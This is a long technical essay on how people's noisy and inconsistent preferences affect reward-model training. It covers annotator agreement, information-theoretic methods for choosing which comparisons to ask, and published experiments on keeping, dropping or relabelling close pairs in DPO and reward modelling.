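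In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, panels of five annotators judged the same 612 pairs of images. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6 percent of pairs when they compared the images directly, and on 52.7 percent when the researchers inferred each person's choice from their ratings. If all five chose at random, at least four would agree 37.5 percent of the time. Ties probably explain part of the gap, since two images can easily get the same rating.

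Figures for one person's consistency are rarer. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68 percent consistency overall. The *TaP* figure for agreement between people is higher, but the two studies used different material, so the figures don't show that people agree with others more than with themselves. The calculation with s and d only works if both come from the same pairs.

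*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both agreement between annotators and each annotator's consistency, although the annotators judged how similar two chatbot answers were, not which was better. Agreement on overall similarity was low, at 0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet individual annotators were highly consistent when the same pair came back much later in reverse order, which is the pattern that real disagreement produces.

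Even then, annotators may disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who have to pick the more "helpful" answer. One takes this to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so asking them twice won't expose the misunderstanding, but asking some annotators to explain how they understand the instructions might.

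### Why "noise rates" mix these causes

Papers on training reward models often give a single noise rate for a whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the following rates for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
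| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The estimates in the last row come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. Nobody asked the annotators again, so a label can look wrong because someone misclicked, the pair was close, the annotator had unusual tastes, or the model is poor at judging answers. The last row therefore doesn't show that almost half of the people who labelled SHP were careless.

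Pan and colleagues also model each answer separately, with a single true score, although HH-RLHF consists of comparisons between answers. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one can therefore look mislabelled even though the annotator chose correctly.

The two groups from the start of this section show why better software can't solve the problem. Suppose each dataset contains one answer per pair, from a randomly chosen annotator. In the first group everyone is indifferent, so no answer is right or wrong. In the second, people have firm but opposite preferences, and only 5 percent of answers go against the annotator's own preference. Both datasets still contain an even mixture of answers, so any method that uses only the options and the choices will estimate the same noise rate for both.

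*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that researchers using preference datasets typically see only the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, so they also can't tell whether an annotator's state changed during the work. At a minimum, a new dataset should record an anonymous annotator ID, the time of each answer and which option was on which side, and repeat some comparisons after a gap. About 400 repeated answers to close pairs are enough to estimate the average switching rate to within 5 percentage points, though the estimate is somewhat less precise if the answers come from only a few people.

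## Choosing which comparisons to ask

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer to a near-tie gives more information about the utility difference u than an answer to any other pair, even though near-ties produce the noisiest answers. Whether a team with a limited budget should ask about near-ties depends on what it wants to learn and how much it already knows.

### What one answer reveals about the utility difference

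Suppose a researcher asks someone the same question many times and estimates u from the share of answers that favour the first option. This works well where a small change in u moves that share a lot and the share varies little by chance. Fisher information combines the two. It is the squared slope of the choice probability p, divided by the variance of a single answer. With p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2u)), the slope is 2p(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the information in one answer is

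(2p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = 4p(1 − p).

Papers that leave out the 2 in the choice formula get p(1 − p).

| Utility difference u | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Information in one answer | Information if 10% of answers are random | Answers for a 95% reliable majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.81 | – |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.61 | 10 |
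| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 3 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.016 | 1 |

A single answer is most informative at u = 0, where both choices are equally likely. The variance is largest there, but the slope is also steepest, and the formula squares the slope. At u = 2, about two in a hundred answers will go against the person's preference. Getting one or three would also be unsurprising, but would give an estimate of 2.3 or 1.7 for u.

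Information from separate answers adds up, even when an algorithm picks each comparison based on earlier answers (*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, 2026). The standard error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred answers give a standard error of 0.10 for a tied pair and 0.38 for a pair at u = 2.

### Settling one pair or learning a general preference

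The last column of the table seems to contradict this. A researcher who uses the majority of a person's answers to decide which of two options that person prefers needs about 2.7p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)² answers to be right 95 percent of the time. For close pairs that is roughly 2.7/u², so halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed. A pair at u = 0.1 needs about 270 answers, and a pair at u = 0.5 needs about 10.

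Both calculations are correct. Each answer about the closer pair is slightly more informative, but the researcher needs a far more precise estimate to tell whether u is positive or negative. At u = 0.1 the standard error has to be about 0.06, while at u = 0.5 it can be 0.3.

The 270 answers also bring very little benefit. If a wrong verdict leaves the person worse off by u, guessing leads to an average loss of 0.05 on the closer pair and 0.25 on the other. A vote that is right 95 percent of the time removes nine tenths of that loss on either pair. Each answer therefore prevents more than a hundred times as much loss on the pair at u = 0.5. Collecting enough answers for a reliable verdict on a single near-tie only makes sense when something outside the preference itself depends on the verdict, such as a contract that goes to the winner.

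A reward model, by contrast, pools choices to estimate weights that apply to every pair. Let x be how much more formal the first of two chatbot answers is and w the weight that an annotator gives to formality, so that u = wx. One choice carries 4p(1 − p)x² units of information about w. As the two answers become more alike, 4p(1 − p) rises towards 1, but x² falls towards zero. The product peaks at u = 1.2, where the annotator picks the preferred answer 92 percent of the time. A pair at u = 0.1 carries only about 2 percent as much information about w as one at the peak, and a pair at u = 2 carries 64 percent as much.

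When answers vary in two or more qualities, a pair can be a near-tie even if the answers are not alike. Suppose an annotator cares equally about formality and completeness. In one pair, the first answer is slightly more formal and the second slightly more complete. In another pair, both differences are ten times as large. The annotator is indifferent in both cases and answers at random, but the pair with the larger differences provides a hundred times as much information about how they trade formality against completeness. If they valued formality slightly more, it would take far fewer answers to detect this with that pair than with the other.

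Liu and colleagues' survey gives the general formula, which multiplies p(1 − p) by the differences between the two options on every feature. Selection methods based on it therefore favor pairs of options that differ a lot but that people like about equally. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this to reward models for chatbots. It recommends comparisons that cover a wide range of feature differences and whose probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1. It scores a set of comparisons by the determinant of their combined information, which is larger for sets that narrow down all the weights together (D-optimal design).

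Options can probably be too different to compare reliably. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people give unreliable answers when options are entirely dissimilar, as well as when they are nearly identical. This fits Manghi and colleagues' finding that people switch more often when a choice involves a conflict between attributes. Under the paper's assumption, the best questions compare moderately different options, and its algorithm constructs these questions directly instead of searching a fixed pool. The point at which options become too different will depend on the material, so it needs to be measured in the same way as the threshold for small differences.

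### When people don't err as the model assumes

These results depend on the logistic curve, and other kinds of error, such as random lapses, could change them. If a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the observed choice probability is 0.05 + 0.9p. The information in an answer then falls from 1.00 to 0.81 at u = 0, but from 0.07 to 0.016 at u = 2.

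Lapses remove more information from comparisons with strong preferences, because only a few unexpected answers distinguished u = 2 from u = 3. With lapses, about 66 answers in a thousand go against a preference of u = 2, and 50 of those are lapses, so an unexpected answer no longer suggests that the preference is weaker than it seemed. Uniform lapses make close pairs relatively more useful to ask about, and they move the best question about the weight w from u = 1.2 to about u = 1. They also increase the number of answers needed to settle a single pair at u = 0.1 from 270 to about 330.

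Lapses may not be uniform, though, because annotators could easily pay less attention when the options look similar. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) represents this by multiplying the utility difference by an attention factor, which multiplies the information at a tie by the square of that factor. An annotator who pays half as much attention to near-ties gives 0.25 units of information per answer. A pair at u = 1 that gets their full attention gives 0.42, so the order in the table reverses. Researchers can't detect this from the choices alone, because a distracted annotator with a strong preference and an attentive one with a weak preference produce the same pattern.

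One response is to guide the annotator's attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own attention factor and has the robot choose, before each question, which features the person should focus on. This helps only if people do focus on those features.

If people guess whenever the difference in value between two options is below a threshold, as in Luce's semiorder, the choice probability has zero slope in that region and the Fisher information is also zero. An algorithm that assumes a logistic curve would still give these pairs the highest possible score and keep selecting them. The test for a flat region should therefore come before active selection.

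### Pairs the model can't predict and pairs the person can't judge

Fisher information doesn't depend on what the learner already knows. If the learner is certain that an annotator is indifferent between two options, asking again teaches it nothing, although the Fisher information is at its maximum. Mutual information takes prior knowledge into account by measuring how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the annotator's preferences.

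Computing that reduction directly is difficult when a model has thousands of parameters. Houlsby and colleagues used the fact that mutual information is symmetric, so the answer reveals as much about the parameters as the parameters would reveal about the answer. The algorithm can then work with a single yes-or-no outcome. The uncertainty of such an outcome, its entropy, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information is

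(entropy of the learner's average prediction) − (average entropy of the person's answer under each possible set of preferences).

Houlsby and colleagues called the resulting selection rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

| What the learner believes about p | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
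| Certainly 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 60% or 40%, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 95% or 5%, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The last row could describe a new annotator choosing between a short answer and a long one. The learner's prior is that people have firm views about length, but it has no evidence of which view this annotator holds. It therefore predicts 50 percent, as in the first row, but a single choice by the annotator would remove nearly all the uncertainty about their view. A rule that selects the pairs with the least confident predictions would treat the two pairs as equally useful to ask about.

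The rows also show why it matters to track which annotator gives each answer. If annotators are evenly divided over length, a model of the average annotator will soon converge on a 50–50 split, and further answers will add no information. But a model that represents each annotator separately can still gain 0.71 bits from each new person.

Fisher information and mutual information agree once the learner's uncertainty is taken into account. If its remaining uncertainty about u is small, with standard deviation τ, then

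mutual information ≈ 0.72 × τ² × Fisher information.

Fisher information describes how sensitive the answer is to u, and τ² describes how much the learner still has to find out about u. When τ is the same for every pair, the closest pairs win. In practice it varies widely. Take two pairs that the learner expects to be exact ties. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an answer yields about 0.007 bits. If it is 1, the true difference could easily be large, and an answer yields about 0.33 bits. (The approximation no longer holds for uncertainty that large, so the second figure comes from the full formula.)

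Mutual information is only as reliable as the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. Developers often get this estimate from an ensemble of reward models. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found that the members of such ensembles quickly became very similar when used to train simulated robots. Robots trained with different members behaved much like robots all trained with one model. Such an ensemble underestimates τ, most seriously for unusual pairs that none of its members was trained on.

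*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that active learning can become less effective when people's preferences don't have the form the algorithm assumes. If someone follows a strict rule, such as never choosing an answer with a factual error, an algorithm that assumes a weighted sum of qualities may keep asking about trade-offs that the person never makes.

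### Stopping once the direction is clear

Zhao and Jun, who only need the direction of each preference, combine uncertainty and closeness in another way. Their practical algorithm estimates a utility difference for each pair, puts a confidence interval around it and computes

(half the width of the interval) − (absolute value of the estimate).

Zhao and Jun's algorithm scores each pair by how far its interval extends across zero, then asks about the pair with the highest score. Suppose the estimates for three pairs are 2.0 ± 1.0, 0.05 ± 0.1 and 0.3 ± 0.7. Choosing by uncertainty alone would select the first pair, even though its direction is already clear. Choosing the estimate closest to zero would select the second, which is already known fairly precisely. The algorithm chooses the third, because the scores are −1, 0.05 and 0.4.

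They prove that this can require far fewer answers than rules that consider only uncertainty. For example, with a hundred unrelated pairs, 99 at u = 0.5 and one at u = 0.05, the majority-vote calculation gives about 1,080 answers for the close pair and about 10 for each of the others. A rule that only evens out uncertainty samples all the pairs at similar rates until the hardest is settled, which takes around 108,000 answers. Stopping each pair when it is clear takes about 2,100, but more than half of those still go to the close pair, where a mistake would matter least.

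Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's public collection of preferences between chatbot answers. They kept the language model fixed, trained only the final scoring layer in batches of 50 comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 runs. With their rule, the model predicted held-out choices better than with random selection or four other methods. Choosing the pairs closest to a predicted tie did poorly at first but eventually caught up. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little.

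They also had each trained model pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 requests, and two other reward models judged the picks. Their rule did better than all five alternatives, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

A simulation showed more clearly how near-ties can cause problems. It had 60 pairs with u between about 0.3 and 0.5 and 40 very close pairs with u between about 0.02 and 0.045, where a person would pick the preferred option only 51 or 52 percent of the time. The close pairs all tested nearly the same combination of features. Selecting the closest pairs meant asking about that combination repeatedly, which left many of the easy pairs unsettled. This method did far worse than every other, including random selection. Zhao and Jun's other algorithm, which plans how to allocate all the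 questions before each round, settled the most pairs after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers.

The simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the chatbot preferences existed before the experiment, so neither test shows how people would respond to one near-tie after another. The theory also assumes that no pair is an exact tie. If a person is indifferent between two options, or guesses when the difference is below some threshold, their answers would never settle the pair. A real project therefore needs a limit on how often it asks about each pair.

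### Robots and the questions people can answer

Robotics researchers encountered unanswerable questions before chatbot developers did. In the 2010s, many of them used volume removal, the halving rule that can favour identical options because it depends only on the learner's average prediction. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with mutual information, which they called information gain. The new rule takes no longer to compute and ranks a pair of identical options as the worst possible question.

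The experiments compared the two methods on three tasks. Fifteen people answered questions about a driving simulation and a simulation of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm that they watched reach for objects. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. After every question, they rated how easy it had been and said whether they could tell the options apart.

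People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart. At the end of each simulation, participants saw a behaviour based on what the robot had learned with each method, and tended to prefer the one based on information gain.

This is good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence for active selection in general, because the study had no group that answered random questions. In the paper's simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The study's participants also ranked the relevant features in plain language before they started, to help them answer consistently. Annotators who haven't thought about their priorities may find the same questions harder.

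The simulations also included an "About Equal" button. It reduced wrong answers under both methods and improved volume removal, because a pair of identical options no longer counted as a perfect question. Information gain still led to faster learning, with or without the button.

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further by training a separate model to predict whether a person will be able to answer. Its four-legged robot learns to walk from comparisons between videos. When someone presses "Can't decide", the system uses the answer to learn which pairs are too hard, but not to learn what the person wants. It then favours pairs that the model predicts people can judge. Small revisions of one walk all look much the same, so the system also trains a new walk from scratch in every round and rewards it for being easy to tell apart from earlier ones.

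One study tested how similar two walks have to be before people decline to choose between them. Five people each judged 105 pairs of videos by which walk was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. For the most similar pairs, they chose "Can't decide" about 60 percent of the time. That share fell as the difference grew and reached zero above 0.4 on the study's scale. When people did choose a side, they were right more than 80 percent of the time at every level of difference, and always right above 0.3.

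So even the hardest pairs produced useful answers. If 40 percent of answers are definite, 80 percent of those are correct, and undecided people would otherwise have guessed, a forced choice would be right about 62 percent of the time. A reliable majority verdict would then take around 45 forced choices, compared with 12 to 15 questions with the button, about five or six of which would get definite answers. The difference is smaller if undecided people would have done better than chance. Five participants are too few to establish these rates for other people, and they were matching a video rather than expressing their own taste. But the results suggest offering the button during selection, even though forced choices are better for measuring a threshold.

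DAPPER's main results come from simulated people, who press "Can't decide" whenever the difference between two options is below a threshold and are always right above it. This setup is close to the best case for avoiding near-ties, because they carry no information about which option is better. With a threshold of 0.4, DAPPER learned the desired walk, while a version without the reward for distinguishable walks needed more than three times as many questions. Methods that compared clips of a single walk failed to learn it within 2,000 questions. Some of DAPPER's advantage came from its more varied walks rather than from avoiding difficult comparisons, since it remained ahead when the threshold was zero and the simulated people could judge every pair.

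Kadokawa and colleagues found that learning slowed when they too strongly favoured pairs that people could easily tell apart. More of the questions got definite answers, but the same few types of comparison came up repeatedly. The best setting favoured easier pairs only slightly.

The method also helped when OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the pairs instead of simulated people. Of its definite answers, 85 percent were correct on DAPPER's pairs, compared with 62 percent on pairs from a single walk. It couldn't decide on 24 percent of DAPPER's pairs, compared with 47 percent of the single-walk pairs.

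Driss and colleagues found a similar pattern with three simulated robots that learned from the same answers but got a bonus for behaving differently from each other. Their simulated people chose at random when the two clips were within 5 or 10 percent of each other in quality. With perfect answers, the three-robot method did about as well as the best single-robot method. When answers were random for differences below 10 percent, it scored about 750 on a walking task, while two single-robot methods scored about 400 and 350. The stronger of those two picked its questions at random from the robot's recent behaviour. Varied options may matter more than a clever rule for choosing among them, particularly when the options would otherwise be nearly identical. The equivalent for chatbots would be to compare answers from different models, or answers given under different instructions, instead of two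 samples from the same model.

### A rule for choosing comparisons

Mutual information is the best starting point for choosing comparisons to train a reward model, as long as the calculation accounts for the errors that annotators actually make. The procedure below assumes that a team has already measured its annotators' threshold, slips and tendency to favor one side.

1. Start with random pairs. A few hundred answers give the model a basis for estimating its own uncertainty. Until then, a predicted tie usually means that it knows nothing about the pair.

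2. Build a varied pool. Include answers from several sources, and remove pairs that are almost identical. Keep pairs in which each answer has a clear advantage of a different kind, because people's trade-offs are what the model most needs to learn.

3. Score each pair by its mutual information. Fit several reward models on different random samples of the answers, and have each predict the annotator's choice. Adjust the predictions for slips, with p replaced by 0.05 + 0.9p if annotators answer one question in ten at random. If the threshold test found a flat region, set p to 50 percent inside it, and the scores of those pairs will fall to zero without a separate rule. Then take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average of the separate entropies.

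4. Subtract a cost for the annotator's time, which is usually higher for close pairs. Bıyık and colleagues include such a cost in their rule, and it can differ from one question to another.

5. Choose varied batches. The 50 pairs with the highest scores may all ask the same thing, since the algorithm scores them before it has seen any of the answers. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, balance how informative the questions are against how similar they are to each other. A simpler method is to sort the pairs into groups by their feature differences and take the best few from each group.

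6. Keep asking some random questions, perhaps one in five. Train one model on these answers and another on an equal number from the selected pairs, and test both on random pairs that neither has seen. If the selected answers don't produce a better model, go back to random selection, which Oh and colleagues found hard to beat and which costs almost nothing to run.

7. If the direction of particular pairs matters, use Zhao and Jun's score for those pairs, with a limit. Decide on the smallest difference worth detecting and ask at most 2.7/u² times, which is 43 times for u = 0.25. If the direction is still unclear, record a tie.

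8. Stop when even the best remaining question is worth less than it costs. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the right moment under their model, because on average no later question can be worth more than the best one available now.

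## Deciding whether to train on close pairs

After collecting answers, a team can keep its close pairs, drop them, give them less weight or change their labels. Published experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because "difficult" can mean that a pair is a tie, that a model has not learned the difference yet, or that the label is wrong. AI systems also supplied most of the labels, so the experiments are weak evidence about noise in human choices.

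### What counts as a difficult pair

Most of these experiments use DPO, which trains a chatbot to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this training. An answer's implicit reward is

β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the frozen copy),

where β sets the scale. The implicit reward gap is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. It shows what the model has learned, not how close the two answers are for a person.

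*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by the rating gap, the difference between the scores that AI raters gave the two answers. Other studies use the gap between a reward model's scores. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses the implicit reward gap of a chatbot already trained with DPO. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses validation loss, ln(1 + exp(−implicit reward gap)), which measures how badly models trained on half of the data predict the labels in the other half.

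The pairs with the highest validation loss are therefore those with the most negative implicit reward gap. Gao and colleagues drop pairs from that end of the ranking, while Qi and colleagues train on them. Near-ties fall in the middle, as these made-up examples show.

| Pair | Rating gap | Implicit reward gap | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference that the model has learned | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
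| Clear difference that it has not learned | 3 | 0 | 0.69 |
| True tie | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Label that the model contradicts | 3 | −3 | 3.05 |

In the last row, either the label or the model could be wrong. The implicit reward gap and the validation loss can't separate a tie from a difference the model hasn't learned, and the rating gap doesn't show whether the label is correct.

The measures also give conflicting results on real data. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps and reward-model gaps barely differed between pairs with low and high validation loss, but Pang and colleagues report a clearer relationship between rating gaps and validation loss. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between reward-model gaps and implicit reward gaps in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with AI ratings.

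### Experiments that favour clear pairs

Gao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 15.5 to 25.3 percent and that of Mistral-7B from 12.5 to 28.9 percent. After correcting for the judge's tendency to favour long answers, the gains were still 7 and 12 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from leaving out hard pairs, not from showing the easy ones first.

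To check whether bad labels were responsible, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40 percent of another dataset, but this did not help. That rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but a large minority could still be wrong, because flipping everything also spoils the correct labels. Flipping also can't correct the labels on ties. Some of the very hardest pairs looked mislabelled. In one, the request was to add punctuation to a short phrase, and the "chosen" answer went on to describe the scenery of the Inside Passage.

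Further down the ranking, the labels were right but the tasks required arithmetic or translation. Dropping such pairs lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model scored 30 percent with ordinary DPO, 29 percent with the easiest 60 percent of the data, and 14 percent with the easiest half. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but a team that filters by validation loss should still check which topics it is removing.

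Deng and colleagues went further and kept only the 10 percent of UltraFeedback pairs with large gaps in both the reward model's scores and the implicit reward. Training on this subset beat training on the full dataset by 3 to 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. Their explanation is that labelling errors make a fitted model underestimate differences. Suppose the true utility difference u is 1, and the labeller's error adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The labeller then picks the better answer 98 percent of the time when u appears to be 2 and 50 percent of the time when it appears to be 0, for an average of 74 percent. A model fitted to those choices would estimate u at only 0.53.

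Selecting pairs with large gaps pushes the estimates back up, and can push them too far. If every label in the selected data fits the model's ranking, the model can always reduce its loss by making all the score differences larger. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend regularization or stopping early. A model with inflated differences may still rank answers well, but its scores would be a poor guide to preference strength.

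Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the gap directly. They had four models write 200 answers to each request, scored the answers with a reward model and paired answers from different points in the score distribution. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 23.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO and the following rates after it.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
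|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above average | 2 below average | 48.2% |
| Best of 200 | Worst of 200 | 43.1% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 1 above average | 34.6% |

The close pairs helped, but less than the clear ones. A follow-up with 400 answers per request suggests that only quite close pairs are a problem. When the chosen answer was the best one, the win rate was 49 percent with a rejected answer two standard deviations below average and 48 percent with an average one. It fell to 42 percent at one standard deviation above average and to 28 percent at two. Part of the decline may be because the rejected answers in these close pairs were also good, so the model never saw a bad answer to avoid.

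### Experiments that favour difficult pairs

Qi and colleagues trained on the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. The table shows how their reward models scored on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
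| Anthropic HH | People | 70.5 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| Skywork | Automated | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Automated | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | Automated | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

Training on the selected pairs always worked better than training on a random sample of the same size, though training on the full dataset was usually slightly better still. In DPO training on four of these datasets, the selected pairs scored about one percentage point higher than a random sample on AlpacaEval 2.

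Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first select pairs where the model disagrees with the label, although they describe the selected pairs as boundary cases about which the model is uncertain. If the model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, which is likely for a dataset as noisy as SHP, all the selected pairs are disagreements rather than near-ties. The result is therefore good evidence that pairs a model gets "wrong" can be useful, but weak evidence about close comparisons. When they used only the lowest 5 percent of SHP, the score fell to 62.8, below the score for a random tenth. That 5 percent is still about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation. Wrong labels may be concentrated there.

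Pang and colleagues did study pairs with similar ratings. They first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found, like the studies above, that results got worse as the rating gap shrank. This may be because DPO rewards only an increase in the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. When the two answers are nearly alike, training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected answer's falls more.

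Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO for the clearer pairs and supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 closest ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for DPO on everything and 8.9 percent for Gao and colleagues' method. (A newer AI judge, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, so they aren't comparable with the ones in Gao and colleagues' paper.)

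The gain was fragile. Fine-tuning on the 18,653 closest pairs instead lowered the win rate to 6.5 percent, and using the gap between a reward model's scores to decide which pairs were close gave 7.1 percent. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO scored 16.6 percent on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, while DPO scored 20.4 percent.

For close pairs, MixDPO fine-tunes the model on the preferred answer instead of training it on which answer is better. If the two answers are about equally good, the rejected one might have worked just as well, and the comparison would have been unnecessary. Fine-tuning on the rejected answers from the same pairs would be a simple test of this.

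Pang and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test of true ties, using DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings. The models learned very little from these pairs. Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 3.7 percent to between 2.7 and 2.9 percent, and Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4 percent to between 3.3 and 4.2 percent.

### Why the results differ

Separating ties from pairs the model has not learned reduces the conflict. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this by subtracting the size of the implicit reward gap from the size of the reward model's gap. If the rating gaps in the first table came from a reward model, the four pairs would score 0, 3, 0 and 0, and the 3 would go to the one clear difference that the model had not learned. Selecting the top 40 percent of pairs by this score worked better than selecting by either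 gap alone, for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B.

Ignoring the signs can keep a mislabeled pair from scoring high. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the chatbot scored the correct one 5.5 points higher. A signed score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and would rank this mislabeled pair among the best for training. The unsigned score is 0.7, which is below average. But the unsigned score also passes over pairs where the label is right and the chatbot is confidently wrong.

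The model used to measure difficulty also matters. Gao and colleagues used models trained on the same dataset, so a high loss suggests that a label conflicts with the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a chatbot that others had already trained, so a low gap may only mean that the new dataset contains different preferences, which is a good reason to train on it. Qi and colleagues also mostly compared their subset with others of the same size, including a random one, whereas Gao and colleagues tested the effect of adding hard pairs to easy ones.

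Larger models seem to handle difficult pairs better. Gao and colleagues got the best results from Qwen-2.5 models by training on the easiest 64 percent of the data at 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81 percent at 14 billion. Many of the pairs that hurt the smallest model's results were therefore probably not ties or errors, since no model can learn an order that doesn't exist. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so a team training a larger one shouldn't copy the percentages.

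The biggest gap in the evidence is on human labels. AI raters or reward models labelled the data in all of the main results except those on SHP and Anthropic HH. A reward model typically gives the same label each time, even on a near-tie, and its biases are consistent enough for another model to learn. People are much less consistent on such pairs, so their labels could be less useful than these experiments suggest. However, training on many pairs averages out random human errors but not a reward model's bias.

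### Keeping, dropping or relabelling

For a reward model, close pairs are worth keeping if several people have judged each one. The share of people who chose each answer can replace the usual all-or-nothing label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such soft labels from four datasets with several annotations per pair. If three out of five people choose the first answer, the label is 0.6, and training moves the estimated u towards 0.2. Training on the majority vote would push u towards ever larger values, and giving the pair less weight would only weaken that push.

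Treating every label as equally doubtful doesn't have the same effect. Gao and colleagues tried DPO assuming that each label had a 60 percent chance of being right. The length-corrected win rate went from 15.1 to 15.2 percent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 17.7 percent for Llama-3-8B.

Automatic relabelling did little better. Flipping the labels that a reward model classified as wrong raised the same win rates to 15.4 and 19.1 percent. It makes more sense to send pairs back to people when the model strongly contradicts the label, because a few more answers will usually show which is wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes pairs whose ratings contradict the recorded choice, but keeps pairs where annotators agree on the better answer and disagree about how much better it is.

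For DPO, it is safer to leave out close pairs with only one human answer, at least until the team has tested them. DPO treats each of those answers as a firm preference, and the experiments with small reward gaps and identical ratings give little reason to expect a benefit from including them.

### A test on your own data

The following experiment takes about 10,000 human answers. Existing data can supply many of them.

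1. Sort a random sample of pairs into three equal bins (close, medium and clear) by the size of the gap between a reward model's scores. Use a reward model that has not trained on these pairs. Ask the same annotators again about 100 pairs from each bin, after a gap and with the sides reversed. If they don't switch more often in the close bin, find a better measure before continuing.

2. Build five training sets with 1,000 answers each. One has 1,000 random pairs, and three have 1,000 pairs from a single bin. The fifth has only 200 pairs from the close bin, but five people judge each one. Add the same 1,000 random pairs to every set, because close pairs normally supplement other data.

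3. Train a reward model on each set, with three random seeds and a separately tuned learning rate. Train the fifth set once with soft labels and once with majority votes, to see whether the soft labels are responsible for any gain.

4. Test all the models on 500 new pairs from each bin. One answer per pair is enough in the medium and clear bins, but get five in the close bin. If people pick the better answer 57 percent of the time there, even a perfect model will match only 57 percent of single answers. Score the close bin by how well the model predicts the share of votes. It also helps to report unanimous and divided pairs separately, as *PLC-DPO* (2026) does with 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair.

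5. Ignore small differences. If two models disagree on 15 percent of the 500 pairs in a bin, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 3.4 percentage points.

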